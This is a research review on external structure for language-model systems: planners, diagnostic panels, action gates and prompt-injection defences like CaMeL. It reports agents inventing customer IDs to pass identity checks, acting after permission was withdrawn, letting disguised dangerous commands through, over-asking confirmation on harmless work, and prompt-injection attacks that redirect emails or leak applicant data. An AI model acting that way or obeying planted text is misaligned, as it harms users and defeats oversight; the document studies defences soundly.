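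The two approaches succeed on different tasks, so a system that ran both would solve more than either alone. Taking the better score in each domain gives 282 tasks, compared with 245 for Gemini alone and 253 for the three planners together. The combined total could be higher, since the systems may have solved different tasks within a domain. The approaches are easy to combine because VAL can check a plan from any source.

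When a classical planner cannot solve a task, it runs out of time or memory and returns nothing, whereas a language model can return a plan that looks finished but contains an impossible step. Gemini produced no valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks, and VAL distinguished those failures from the successes.

The planners need far fewer computing resources. Each used a single processor core and 8 GiB of memory, and typically finished within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time than the planners, even when they solve as many tasks.

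The test also accepted any valid plan, regardless of length. In the block puzzles, Gemini often unstacked everything onto the table and built the goal from scratch, which can take many unnecessary moves. The three planners in the test do not guarantee the shortest plan either. Other classical planners do, and Corrêa and colleagues know of no method based purely on a language model that can, so classical planners keep a decisive lead on problems that require this guarantee.

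### Two planning abilities

Some tests find that language models plan well, but other recent tests still find them unreliable. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (July 2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that planning draws on two abilities, only one of which improves as models grow.

They tested open models from three families on 1,040 questions of eight kinds. Some questions concern a single step, such as which actions are possible now or what will be true after one of them. Others concern all possible sequences of actions, such as whether any sequence can make a certain fact true, or which facts must become true at some point in every successful plan.

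Huang and colleagues then used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, to infer how many separate abilities lay behind the answers. The model that fitted best, after a penalty for complexity, had two:

$$P(\text{correct})=\sigma(\theta_1-b_1)\times\sigma(\theta_2-b_2),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are a language model's two abilities, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the amounts of each that a question demands. Because the formula multiplies the two terms, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. If the terms are 0.9 and 0.3, the chance of a correct answer is 27%, and raising the first term to 1 increases it only to 30%.

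Huang and colleagues call the first ability *operational reasoning*, which covers single steps, and the second *structural enumeration*, which covers the whole range of possible situations. Operational reasoning improved with larger models and longer reasoning, while structural enumeration stayed roughly flat. The statistical evidence for the split is modest, since adding the second ability raised the accuracy of predictions of unseen answers only from 84.7% to 86.1%. The later experiments are more informative.

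In one study, the models worked inside an agent program that kept files of situations still to explore, situations already visited and dead ends. For seven of the eight models, this worked no better than ordinary step-by-step reasoning. In another, Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B a correct list of everything reachable, and its score on reachability questions rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. When the model had to write its own program to produce the list, the score fell to 35.4%, mostly because the program described the problem wrongly. A deliberately wrong list also pushed the score far below the baseline. Outside structure helped when it supplied correct information that the model could not produce for itself, which scratch files alone did not do.

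The correct lists did not, however, improve scores on questions about facts that must become true at some point in every plan, and they raised the score on the hardest kind of question only from 6.9% to 10.0%.

The split could explain why both sides of the dispute have good evidence. Finding a valid plan takes only one path that works, while showing that no better plan exists, or that no sequence of actions leads to a forbidden result, requires ruling out every other path. A model could become excellent at the first task and stay poor at the second. Whether this describes the strongest models is unknown, because Huang and colleagues tested no leading commercial systems and no model larger than 27 billion parameters. Gemini's results give some reason to doubt it, since it is hard to find a plan hundreds of steps long without some sense of what is reachable.

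### The same model with and without a panel of doctors

Medicine offers a direct comparison of strong models with and without added structure. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic system. The paper appeared in *Science* on October 22, 2026, according to *Microsoft Says Its New AI Is More Than Twice as Good* (Yildirim, 2026).

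Each test case starts with two or three sentences about a patient. The system can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, and a program adds up the estimated cost. In MAI-DxO, one language model plays five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and the second picks tests that would tell them apart. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and the fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little. The fifth checks the panel's work for consistency.

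In one case, a hospital patient being treated for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3, working alone, focused on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital, asked the patient about hand sanitiser and confirmed the diagnosis with a blood test, at a total cost of $795.

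Most news coverage compared MAI-DxO with physicians, but the researchers also report results for the model alone. The GPT-5 figures are from the public version of the paper, as reported in DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), and the o3 figures are from the 2025 preprint. Both sets cover the same 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

| System | Correct | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
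| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| GPT-5 with MAI-DxO | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget (2026) | 80.9% | $2,241 |

Physicians who could consult reference materials were right about 36% of the time. GPT-5 alone would have beaten them by 43 percentage points, so the panel added only about four points to the 47-point lead in the headline comparison. According to Begeek's *DxO* (2026), the results depend heavily on the underlying model, and the panel's benefit was limited on emergency cases.

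The panel improved accuracy more for weaker models. Across all the models in the preprint, it raised accuracy by an average of 11 points, but the gains for o3 and the smaller o4-mini were too small to be statistically significant. The cost savings were significant for both. With GPT-5, the panel cut costs by 35%, and the budgeted version cost 73% less than GPT-5 alone and was slightly more accurate.

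Some of that saving may have come simply from a difference in instructions. In the prompt printed in the preprint, the models working alone were instructed to ask for enough tests to reach a diagnosis, with no mention of cost, while the panel included a member whose only job was to save money. Adding a sentence about cost to the ordinary prompt might have achieved part of the same reduction, but Nori and colleagues do not report trying this.

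MAI-DxO also leaves the decisions with the language model. A single model plays all five doctors, their consensus determines the next step, and another language-model call produces the cost estimates in the budgeted version. The structure makes the model's reasoning more disciplined but sets no firm limit on what the system may do.

### Does general learning make the structure obsolete?

The computer scientist Rich Sutton gave the best-known argument against hand-built structure in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that building researchers' knowledge of a problem into a program helps at first. But as computing power grows, general methods that can use it keep improving, while the built-in knowledge stays the same. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, the general methods eventually performed better.

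Medical diagnosis has followed a similar course. Nori and colleagues recall that decades ago, researchers used explicit probabilities and decision theory to build expert-level diagnostic programs for kidney disease, pathology and trauma. These programs never spread widely because specialists had to supply the probabilities linking every finding to every disease. Language models now learn much of that knowledge from text.

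The planning results support the same conclusion. Three successive generations of OpenAI's models solved 0, 20 and 205 tasks without an added planner. Structure also tends to help less as models improve. The panel produced smaller gains for stronger models, and precomputed policies brought no improvement on retail tasks the model could already solve. A scaffold can even make a strong model perform worse, as when a memory of extracted facts led to worse answers than the full conversation did.

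The case against outside structure is less clear than it looks. Sutton named learning and search as two general methods that improve with computing power, and classical planners are search programs. The benefit of structure also hasn't always shrunk as models improved. MAI-DxO raised GPT-5's accuracy slightly more than it had raised o3's.

Even if the argument is right about ability, a better model can replace only the structure that exists to improve performance. Some structure exists to guarantee that certain things never happen, and a higher average score does not provide that guarantee. Suppose a shop receives 10,000 late refund requests a year and its model correctly refuses 99.9% of them. The shop still pays ten that it should have refused. A gate that compares the delivery date with the 30-day limit blocks all ten, provided the date is right and every payment passes through the gate.

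Testing the model is a poor substitute for such a gate, which a person can check in minutes by reading a few lines of code. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a million requests, the shop would need to run about three million test requests with no failures, and the result would apply only if future requests resembled the tests.

The reply has limits too. If the model really failed only once in a million requests, the shop would lose one $240 refund a century, and the gate might cost more to maintain than it saved. The gate might also block refunds that a sensible employee would have allowed. A guarantee is worth most when a single failure would be very costly, or when somebody is trying to cause one.

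A solver both finds a solution and provides guarantees about it, so a stronger model can replace it only in part. When any valid plan will do, a model such as Gemini 3.1 Pro can take over the search, and a checker like VAL still guarantees that the system releases no invalid plan. Checking is easy because the program only has to follow the plan step by step. Proving that a plan is the cheapest is much harder because it means ruling out every cheaper alternative. If the shop asked a strong model how to get the replacement coffee machine to its customer by Friday, a simple program could confirm that the proposed delivery would arrive in time, but the shop would still need a solver to confirm that no cheaper delivery would.

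## Do fixed rules outside the model prevent forbidden actions?

An action gate such as the shop's 30-day limit is reliable only if every action passes through it and the facts it checks are correct and current. In recent tests, these conditions failed in many ways.

### How an action gate works

An action gate handles each action in four steps:

1. The model proposes an action in a fixed format, such as "refund, order A173, $240, faulty".
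2. The gate looks up the facts it needs, such as the delivery date, in the shop's own records. It does not take the model's word for them.
3. It applies the rules to the proposal and those facts.
4. It carries out the action, refuses it and tells the model why, or refers it to a person.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a gate of this kind for agents. The example rule in its *Understanding Cedar policies* lets a user named John issue refunds below $500 through one tool. AWS explains elsewhere that the gate denies any action unless a rule permits it, and that a rule forbidding an action overrides any rule permitting it.

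A test in AWS's *policy integration* guide includes a request for a $750 refund for a "defective product". A gate refuses the request because the amount exceeds its $500 limit. The rule does not use the stated reason, so a more persuasive one would not change the result.

The code mistranslates even this short rule. The English version allows refunds of "$500 or less", but the code requires an amount below 500, so the gate would block a refund of exactly $500. The rule also checks only the current proposal. An agent could pay out $750 as two refunds of $375 unless the gate looked up what the shop had already refunded on that order. The $240 coffee-machine refund would also pass the amount rule, and the gate would send it to staff only if it looked up the delivery date.

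### Why models check their own actions badly

Developers could check each action with explicit rules or with a language model. *VerAct* (Nguyen, 2026) compared several approaches over 28,080 episodes with four language models. In its design, a model proposes actions and a symbolic verifier checks them against explicit rules. This design succeeded in 80.1% of episodes with no constraint violations, while guardrails based on code generation succeeded in 15.4%.

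Having language models verify their own actions reduced performance by 41%. Nguyen attributes 62.9% of the errors to confusion about time and 33.5% to arithmetic. At the refund desk, a model might treat a delivery from 41 days ago as recent or add up earlier refunds wrongly. Ordinary code does both calculations reliably.

The 80.1% is more informative than the absence of violations, which any sound verifier guarantees if every action passes through it. The gap between 80.1% and 15.4% depends partly on where the rules came from. Starting with correct rules leaves out the work of writing them, which a business would have to do itself.

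Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, had a small open model plan, act and check its own actions on simulated airline and retail tasks. The checker intervened in up to 94% of episodes, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule. After a block, they succeeded at most 21% of the time, and almost never on complex retail tasks. With the extra checking, the agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

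Many of the violations came from agents inventing a customer's ID to get past an identity check. The scaffold contributed, because after three attempts in one turn it carried out the last proposal even if the checker had rejected it. Sah and colleagues chose this rule so that episodes would not stall, and they counted the resulting violations, but a checker in real use would have to block every action it rejects. Larger models would probably recover from a refusal more often.

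### A written instruction compared with a gate

Accountants have long barred anyone who requests a payment from also approving it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies this principle to agents that run commands on a computer. One component drafts an action, a gate judges it, an executor runs it, and an auditor reviews the log.

Jing first tested a written instruction with no gate, giving three models the same prompt to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. Each model judged 150 cases five times. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra treated "please execute this" as permission and never refused a dangerous operation. Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash were overcautious with harmless work, asking for confirmation in 28.0% and 62.7% of calls respectively, but they still let through about nine in ten of the dangerous commands that Jing had disguised.

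Those failure rates apply to agents running without supervision. Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission because an agent working alone might approve its own request. Some of the commands would not have run if an attentive person had answered the requests.

The answers also varied between runs, even at temperature zero, so a single run could make an unreliable safeguard look consistent. Depending on the model, all five answers matched in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases. This is a demanding measure, because a model that gave its usual answer 87% of the time on every case would give five matching answers only about half the time ($0.87^5\approx0.50$). Jing did not isolate the cause of the variation, but numerical variation on shared servers is one possibility.

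Jing then tested gates on 117 disguised commands and 54 harmless tasks.

| Protection | Disguised commands allowed | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules applied to the command's text | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full gate, with approvals and audit | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full gate plus operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The rules alone missed many commands because a computer accepts several names for the same file, and a short Python script can delete a file without the usual delete command. The sandbox limits which files the agent can change, however it writes the command. It stopped 27 of the 36 commands that had passed the gate, which means the operating system provided much of the final protection.

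A refund tool is easier to guard because it accepts only a few fields. But in Jing's tests, a version that accepted only structured proposals still allowed 4 of 18 attacks.

The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran the relevant commands on the real sandbox, 5 of 66 (7.6%) had an effect. The close match is partly luck, since none of those five were among the commands the simulation predicted would work. One of the five silently deleted a file outside the permitted folder, because the sandbox restricted deletion on only one disk volume.

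The full system refused six harmless tasks, all of which the gate had approved. Jing traces these refusals to a mismatch between the folders the gate allowed and the smaller area the sandbox let the agent change. Expanding the sandbox's writable area to match the gate might allow some of these tasks to succeed, but it would also give an attacker more files to change.

The tests exposed four programming faults that design review had missed. One made the gate refuse every proposal of two kinds, which looked like strictness. Another let an agent use the same approval twice. In an early version, an agent could also get a file approved, replace its contents and run it. After the executor began checking the file's exact bytes before running it, the system blocked 90.3% of such attacks, up from 61.3%.

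### Does an approved action get done?

When a gate refers an action to a person, the system must not take the action if the person rejects it, and must complete it if the person approves. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested both requirements in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*.

Three models each handled 100 retail cases twice, once with an approval and once with a rejection. No model carried out a rejected action in 300 runs, and together they completed 293 of the 300 approved ones. In one failure, the agent cancelled the first of two orders and then asked again about the second, although the customer had already approved both. Some of the other failures were reasonable, such as checking again after a price difference emerged.

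The software around the models lost more of the approved work. CrewAI, a framework for building agents, failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions when a workflow resumed after a pause. It had stored the approvals but no longer had the approved steps in its schedule. It blocked all 672 rejected actions, so a test of refusals alone would have given it a perfect score. After a repair to the scheduling code, it completed all 672 approved actions. The test repeated 42 proposals under conditions that triggered the fault, so 50% is not the failure rate to expect in ordinary use.

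Deng and colleagues also examined public workflows for n8n, a tool that connects applications. In 4 of 59, clicking "Reject" did not stop the protected action. Three never checked the answer and went on to send a customer a reply, queue a video for production or publish a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection branch but recorded the status as "Approved". All four would have passed an inspection that only checked for an approval step.

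### When permission expires before the action

Suppose a manager approves a refund, then withdraws her approval after learning that the customer's bank has already returned the money. If the agent has prepared the payment by then, the refund may still go through. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use failure because the facts change between the check and the action.

Deng and colleagues tested an agent built with Agno, another agent framework. A person approved a transfer on condition that a certain reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then reduced the balance, and the agent made the transfer anyway in all four test runs.

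Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, found related faults in 17 security advisories for three agent products. In five cases, an approval remained in force after something important had changed. For example, the agent OpenClaw could run a script that somebody had rewritten since the user approved it. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with hidden arguments. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the sample doesn't show how common such faults are across the industry.

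Santos-Grueiro then gave five models 18 tasks in which, partway through, the owner withdrew permission or changed a fact the permission depended on. The prompt told the models to act only while the permission and its conditions held. The table shows how often the models finished with an unauthorised action when no gate stopped them.

| Model | No signal | Told of the change | Could check a status tool |
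|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

(Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some of the requests.)

The stronger models nearly always complied with a change once it appeared in their input, but only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly used the status tool to check for changes. Even a model that checks regularly cannot respond to a change that happens between its last turn and the action, as happened in one experiment with LangChain, another framework.

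Success rates can hide these violations. On three tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, four of the models changed customer records after losing permission. The official scorer gave all those runs full credit because it checked only the final database.

Santos-Grueiro's remedy is *commit-time authorization*, which checks permission in the same indivisible operation that makes the change. The approval must still be in force, cover this exact action, and rest on facts that are still true. Any earlier steps it depends on must also be complete, and the route by which the action arrived must still be open. A single approval has to meet all these conditions. If $J$ is an approval and $s$ a condition, the requirement is

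$$\exists J\;\forall s:\ J\text{ meets }s$$

A poorly designed gate might check the weaker formula $\forall s\,\exists J$, which lets different approvals meet different conditions. Suppose a manager approves a refund, the order record changes, and she approves the refund again but then withdraws the second approval. The first approval is still in force but refers to the old record, while the second matches the new record but is no longer in force. A gate that separately checked whether any approval was in force and whether any approval matched the record would issue the refund. Santos-Grueiro constructed cases of this kind but found none in the advisories.

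With commit-time checks, the test services made no unauthorised changes. The full process took about 50 milliseconds, and the shared checking software took on average less than one millisecond longer than a simpler checker. Refused writes can be a bigger drawback than the delay. When sixteen workers tried to change the same record at once, one succeeded and the other fifteen failed, because the first change made their approvals out of date. The rule also blocked some writes after a change to a field the agent had never read.

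### Following the rules and still doing harm

"No violations" means that no action broke a written rule. Harm is still possible if the rule omits something or the facts are wrong.

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a $100 expense claim that nobody has properly approved. In tests with invalid proofs of approval, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super requested the forbidden action in 52.1% of trials and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 almost never did. The gate carried out none of the requests, as its design guarantees, so differences in the models' judgement did not affect whether the forbidden action was carried out.

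But the gate could check only who had signed the approval and whether the signature was current and covered the action. If an authorised signer vouched for a false claim, the proof was valid and the gate let the action through. Zhu and colleagues define the *authority cut* as the smallest number of signers an attacker must compromise to produce a valid proof for a false claim. The authority cut is one when a single signature is enough, and two when the rule requires any two of three signers. In a test with Llama, false claims never succeeded when fewer signers than this were compromised, and always succeeded when exactly this number were.

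More signatures make fraud harder, but they don't establish that the claim is true. They may also discourage legitimate work. In one test of the two-of-three rule, Claude proceeded with only 0.8% of the true claims.

Fixed rules cannot enforce every safety requirement. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined the safety requirements in three benchmarks that state them precisely. Fixed rules could enforce 74% of them, and 95% of those needed only simple checks, such as refusing to cancel a flight that the passenger has already taken. The other 26% need a different safeguard.

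Many organisations may not have written down even the enforceable part. Of 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 61% gave the agent no safety requirements, and another 24% gave only broad goals such as refusing "anything unsafe". A programmer cannot turn that goal into a fixed rule until somebody decides which actions count as unsafe.

### How much legitimate work does a gate block?

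Gates can prevent violations without reducing the amount of work that agents complete. When the rules were only in the prompt, Hong and colleagues found violations of enforceable requirements in 20% to 78% of tasks. Fixed rules outside the model eliminated a large class of these violations, and agents completed at least as many tasks as before. One likely reason is that an agent finds out from a refusal what went wrong while it can still try something else. Without the gate, the agent may finish with the wrong result.

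The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes Agent-C, a system that checks a tool call against rules about the order of actions while the model is still writing it. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C makes the model generate one that complies. This raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task success from 66.1% to 70.6%.

Other gates improve safety without making the agent much more capable. *SAGE* (2026) describes a gate for robots. Across 38 tasks with four models, it blocked 206 impossible or badly ordered actions, such as trying to put an object into a closed container. *SAGE* presents the gate as a safety layer and does not claim that it improves accuracy in general.

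These results look very different from the low recovery rates measured by Sah and colleagues, whose agents ran on small models, had a limited number of turns, and received criticism from another call to the same model. A capable agent is less likely to stall when a gate gives it an exact reason for the refusal, but it also needs an authorised alternative. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, three strong models lost permission to publish code to a live system. In 11 of 12 runs, they instead published it to a test system for which they had separate permission.

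*Look Before You Leap* (2026) measures the trade-off with two metrics. *Applicability* is the share of all proposed actions that are correct and that the gate admits. *Safety* is one minus the share of admitted actions that fail silently, meaning they do the wrong thing without producing an error. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions and the gate admits 80. If 76 of those are correct and four fail silently, applicability is 76% and safety is 95%. The developer sets a minimum level of safety, then chooses the threshold that gives the highest applicability while meeting that minimum.

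False refusals come from checks that compare an action with an incomplete or uncertain reference, not from exact checks, such as whether a required program is installed. *Look Before You Leap* accepts false refusals because the agent can try again, whereas a harmful action may be irreversible. That is reasonable for most refunds, which staff can pay the next day, but less so when delay causes harm, as when an agent needs to freeze an account before a thief empties it.

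## Does separation hold against hostile text?

An action gate checks what the model proposes, but an attacker can try to change the proposal. In *prompt injection*, the attacker plants text in a document, message or web page, and the model wrongly treats it as an instruction. The attacker doesn't need access to the system, only a way to put text where the system will read it. A safeguard that catches nearly every accidental mistake may do much worse against an attacker, who can keep trying inputs until one gets through.

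### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

Before each call, the scaffold joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved text into a single sequence of tokens, so the model may follow instructions planted in the retrieved text. The programmer Simon Willison named this problem prompt injection, after SQL injection, an attack in which a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command and the database runs part of that text. Programmers fixed SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, but a language model has only one input. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, writes that there is no known reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of its input while safely processing another. Developers can mark passages as untrusted and train the model to ignore instructions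 inside them, which makes mistakes rarer but doesn't rule them out.

Strong models now resist the standard attacks well. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, gave five models office, banking and travel tasks containing planted instructions. With no defence outside the model, 36.1% of attacks worked on GPT-4.1 and 24.6% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% worked on Claude Fable 5 and none of 949 on GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable to other attacks, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed. In a large test, attackers who adapted to their target broke every frontier model they tried. Willison considers even a 99% detection rate a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the other 1%.

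In a plain chat, the user supplies nearly all the text, so other people have few chances to insert hostile text. Retrieval brings in text by strangers, such as a supplier's email, a web page or a comment on a support ticket. Tools increase the possible harm, because a model that misreads an instruction can then send money or private files instead of just giving a bad answer.

### Two models and an interpreter

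In 2023 Willison proposed splitting the work between two models. A *privileged* model sees the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. That text goes to a *quarantined* model, which has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's output by name, as in "show the user summary 1", without seeing what it contains.

This is one of six designs in a 2025 paper that Willison (2025) summarises in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. In the simplest design, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. In another, the agent commits to its tool calls before it reads any untrusted text. If asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss, it first commits to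 looking up the calendar and emailing the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can then corrupt the text of the email but cannot change the recipient.

The recipient is safe in that example because the user named him. When the address itself comes from untrusted text, neither a fixed plan nor a second model is enough. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich built CaMeL to close this gap and described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in the last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The system then works as follows:

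1. The privileged model, which sees only that request, writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program one step at a time. When a step needs something from the notes, the quarantined model extracts it.
3. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
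4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a written policy and either allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

Simplified, the program looks like this:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
address  = ask_reader("Bob's email address", notes)
title    = ask_reader("the document Bob asked for", notes)
document = fetch_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
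```

If an attacker replaces Bob's address in the shared notes with their own, the quarantined model returns the attacker's address. With only the two models, the document would go to the attacker. In CaMeL, `address` carries the label of the notes, which other people can edit. The policy for `send_email` requires a trusted recipient, such as one on a list the user has approved, so the interpreter stops at the last line without sending the document.

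Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the rule for combining labels. If the program computes $z$ from $x$ and $y$, then

$$\ell_z=\ell_x\sqcup\ell_y$$

where $\ell$ is a value's label and $\sqcup$ takes the more restrictive of the two. Trusted and untrusted data together give untrusted data, and public and secret data give secret data.

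The interpreter does not check whether the address is really Bob's. If the notes had held his real address, it would have stopped at the same line unless that address was already on the trusted list. CaMeL can therefore block an attack without detecting it, but for the same reason it also interrupts legitimate tasks.

### How much work still gets done

Researchers usually test these defences on AgentDojo, a set of 97 everyday tasks in email, banking, travel and the chat program Slack. Accounts of CaMeL's score differ because the paper was revised. The first version reported that CaMeL solved 67% of tasks, and the revised version reports 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

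The gap is wider with some models. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) lists CaMeL's published result with GPT-4o as 53.6% of tasks solved and no successful attacks. Without a defence, GPT-4o solved 83.0% of tasks, but 57.7% of the attacks succeeded. CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

Other teams have since run CaMeL and found a larger drop in task performance. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run of adapted CaMeL code in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the system solved only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The rival design that paper introduces solved 59 but had a worse record against attacks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran the banking tasks with two models. With the policies switched on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished and solved 37.5% of tasks, about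 half as many as with the policies off. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all attacks while maintaining "comparable task performance". The reruns support the claim about attacks much better than the claim about task performance.

Garby and colleagues also examined the fixed plan and the policies separately. They paired each of 16 banking tasks with each of nine attacks, for 144 combinations. In 97 of them, the attack requires a tool call or file that the task's plan would not normally include, such as a payment during a request to summarise recent transactions. Fixing the plan in advance is generally enough to defeat those attacks. In the other 47, the plan already contains the kind of call the attacker wants, and only the policies can stop it. With the policies off, some attacks got through. Readers therefore need to know whether the policies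 were on to interpret a published figure for CaMeL.

The fixed plan also failed occasionally. One task required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that could carry out whatever tool calls the file named, so the attacker could again control the plan through the file's text.

*INFUSE* (2026) reports a result that goes against CaMeL more directly. In tests on five models, with 200 combinations of attack and task for each, a "CaMeL-style" control produced no clear drop in successful attacks. The control was an adaptation for agents that work through a command line, and *INFUSE* limits its conclusion to that version. Still, CaMeL's guarantee holds only for a particular interpreter with correct labels and policies, so a product that copies the general idea does not inherit it.

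Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a simpler defence, in which a language model cleans each tool's output before the agent reads it. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, this filter stopped every attack and the agent still solved 74.1% of tasks, about 20 points more than with CaMeL. But on another benchmark, 16.3% of attacks succeeded, partly because that benchmark counts some harmless tool calls as attacks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that the common benchmarks are too easy and need attacks that adapt to the defence. Kolluri and colleagues cite a study in which adaptive attackers broke a dozen defences that rely on a model's judgement. The filter's zero attack success rate on AgentDojo applies only to the attacks tested, whereas CaMeL's follows from its rules, as long as its assumptions hold.

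### What the guarantee leaves out

CaMeL assumes that the user, the privileged model and the tools are trustworthy and that hostile text comes only from outside data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists trust in the first prompt as one of three gaps, along with manipulated output and *side channels*, which are indirect ways for information to leak. Trusting the user suits a personal assistant, whose user has no reason to attack herself. At the refund desk, the customer may be the attacker, so the shop would have to treat the customer's message as untrusted data and use its own written procedure as the trusted request.

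Some tasks require an agent to follow untrusted text. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, and someone has changed the account number in it, the agent can't tell the altered payment from the one the user intended. Garby and colleagues consider such cases a limit of origin tracking in general. The system can either refuse every payment that depends on the file or trust the file.

False data can also influence which part of a plan runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this *branch steering*. For example, a plan might include a step for closing a cookie notice if one appears, and a misleading advertisement can make the quarantined model report a notice that isn't there. The agent then follows a step its own planner wrote, but clicks where the attacker wants. Policies can limit the damage when a tool has a clear function, such as sending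 email, but they help much less with a mouse click, which could do almost anything.

Garby and colleagues also found leaks in the label tracking. Suppose a program sets a marker to "rich" and changes it only if the account balance is low. CaMeL labels the marker as secret only when the line that changes it runs. If the balance is high, that line never runs, so the marker keeps its public label even though it reveals something about the balance. Researchers have known about this kind of leak since the 1970s, but it is easy to miss in a new interpreter.

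People still have to write the policies and keep them up to date, and users have to answer requests for approval. Willison worries that users who see too many requests will start approving everything, which would let the altered address through.

### Getting the usefulness back

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori that always tracks where data came from but lets a plan *endorse* untrusted data, or explicitly mark it as acceptable for a certain use. Randori solved about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on. Attacks succeeded in two of the 1,296 runs that were attacked, and both involved a request to pay whatever a file said. Without endorsement, Randori blocked that attack too but solved fewer tasks.

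Randori's interpreter also comes with proofs, checked in Lean, that untrusted data cannot get past a correctly written tool check unless the plan endorses it. The proofs rule out the kind of labelling leak found in CaMeL. They don't show that the plan's endorsements are wise. The privileged model makes these decisions before any hostile text can reach it, but it may still be too permissive.

Kolluri and colleagues leave endorsement to a person instead. They also argue that the usual comparison is unfair to designs like CaMeL, because in practice an undefended agent has to ask for approval before every consequential action, while an agent that tracks origins needs to ask only when a label breaks a policy. Their agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES, an earlier Microsoft system that also keeps untrusted text away from the planning model. Prudentia gives the planning model the policies so that it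 can choose steps that won't need approval.

If an email lists ten jobs that each need a protected tool, approving them one at a time takes ten decisions, while endorsing the email takes one. The table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents using OpenAI's o3-mini completed without asking anybody anything.

| Agent | Completed with no human approval |
|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential action | 24.3% |
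| Basic origin tracking | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals across the benchmark, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). The researchers assumed that the person would catch every malicious request. Endorsement makes that assumption more important, because one careless approval of the email would release all ten jobs.

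Systems with several agents need a further repair. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL. One read a database, another sent messages and the third coordinated them. When the coordinator passed on a summary of the database, the data lost its "untrusted" label. The messaging agent treats whoever calls it as a trusted user, so it received the summary as part of its instructions. Text planted in the database then made it email job applicants' details to an outsider.

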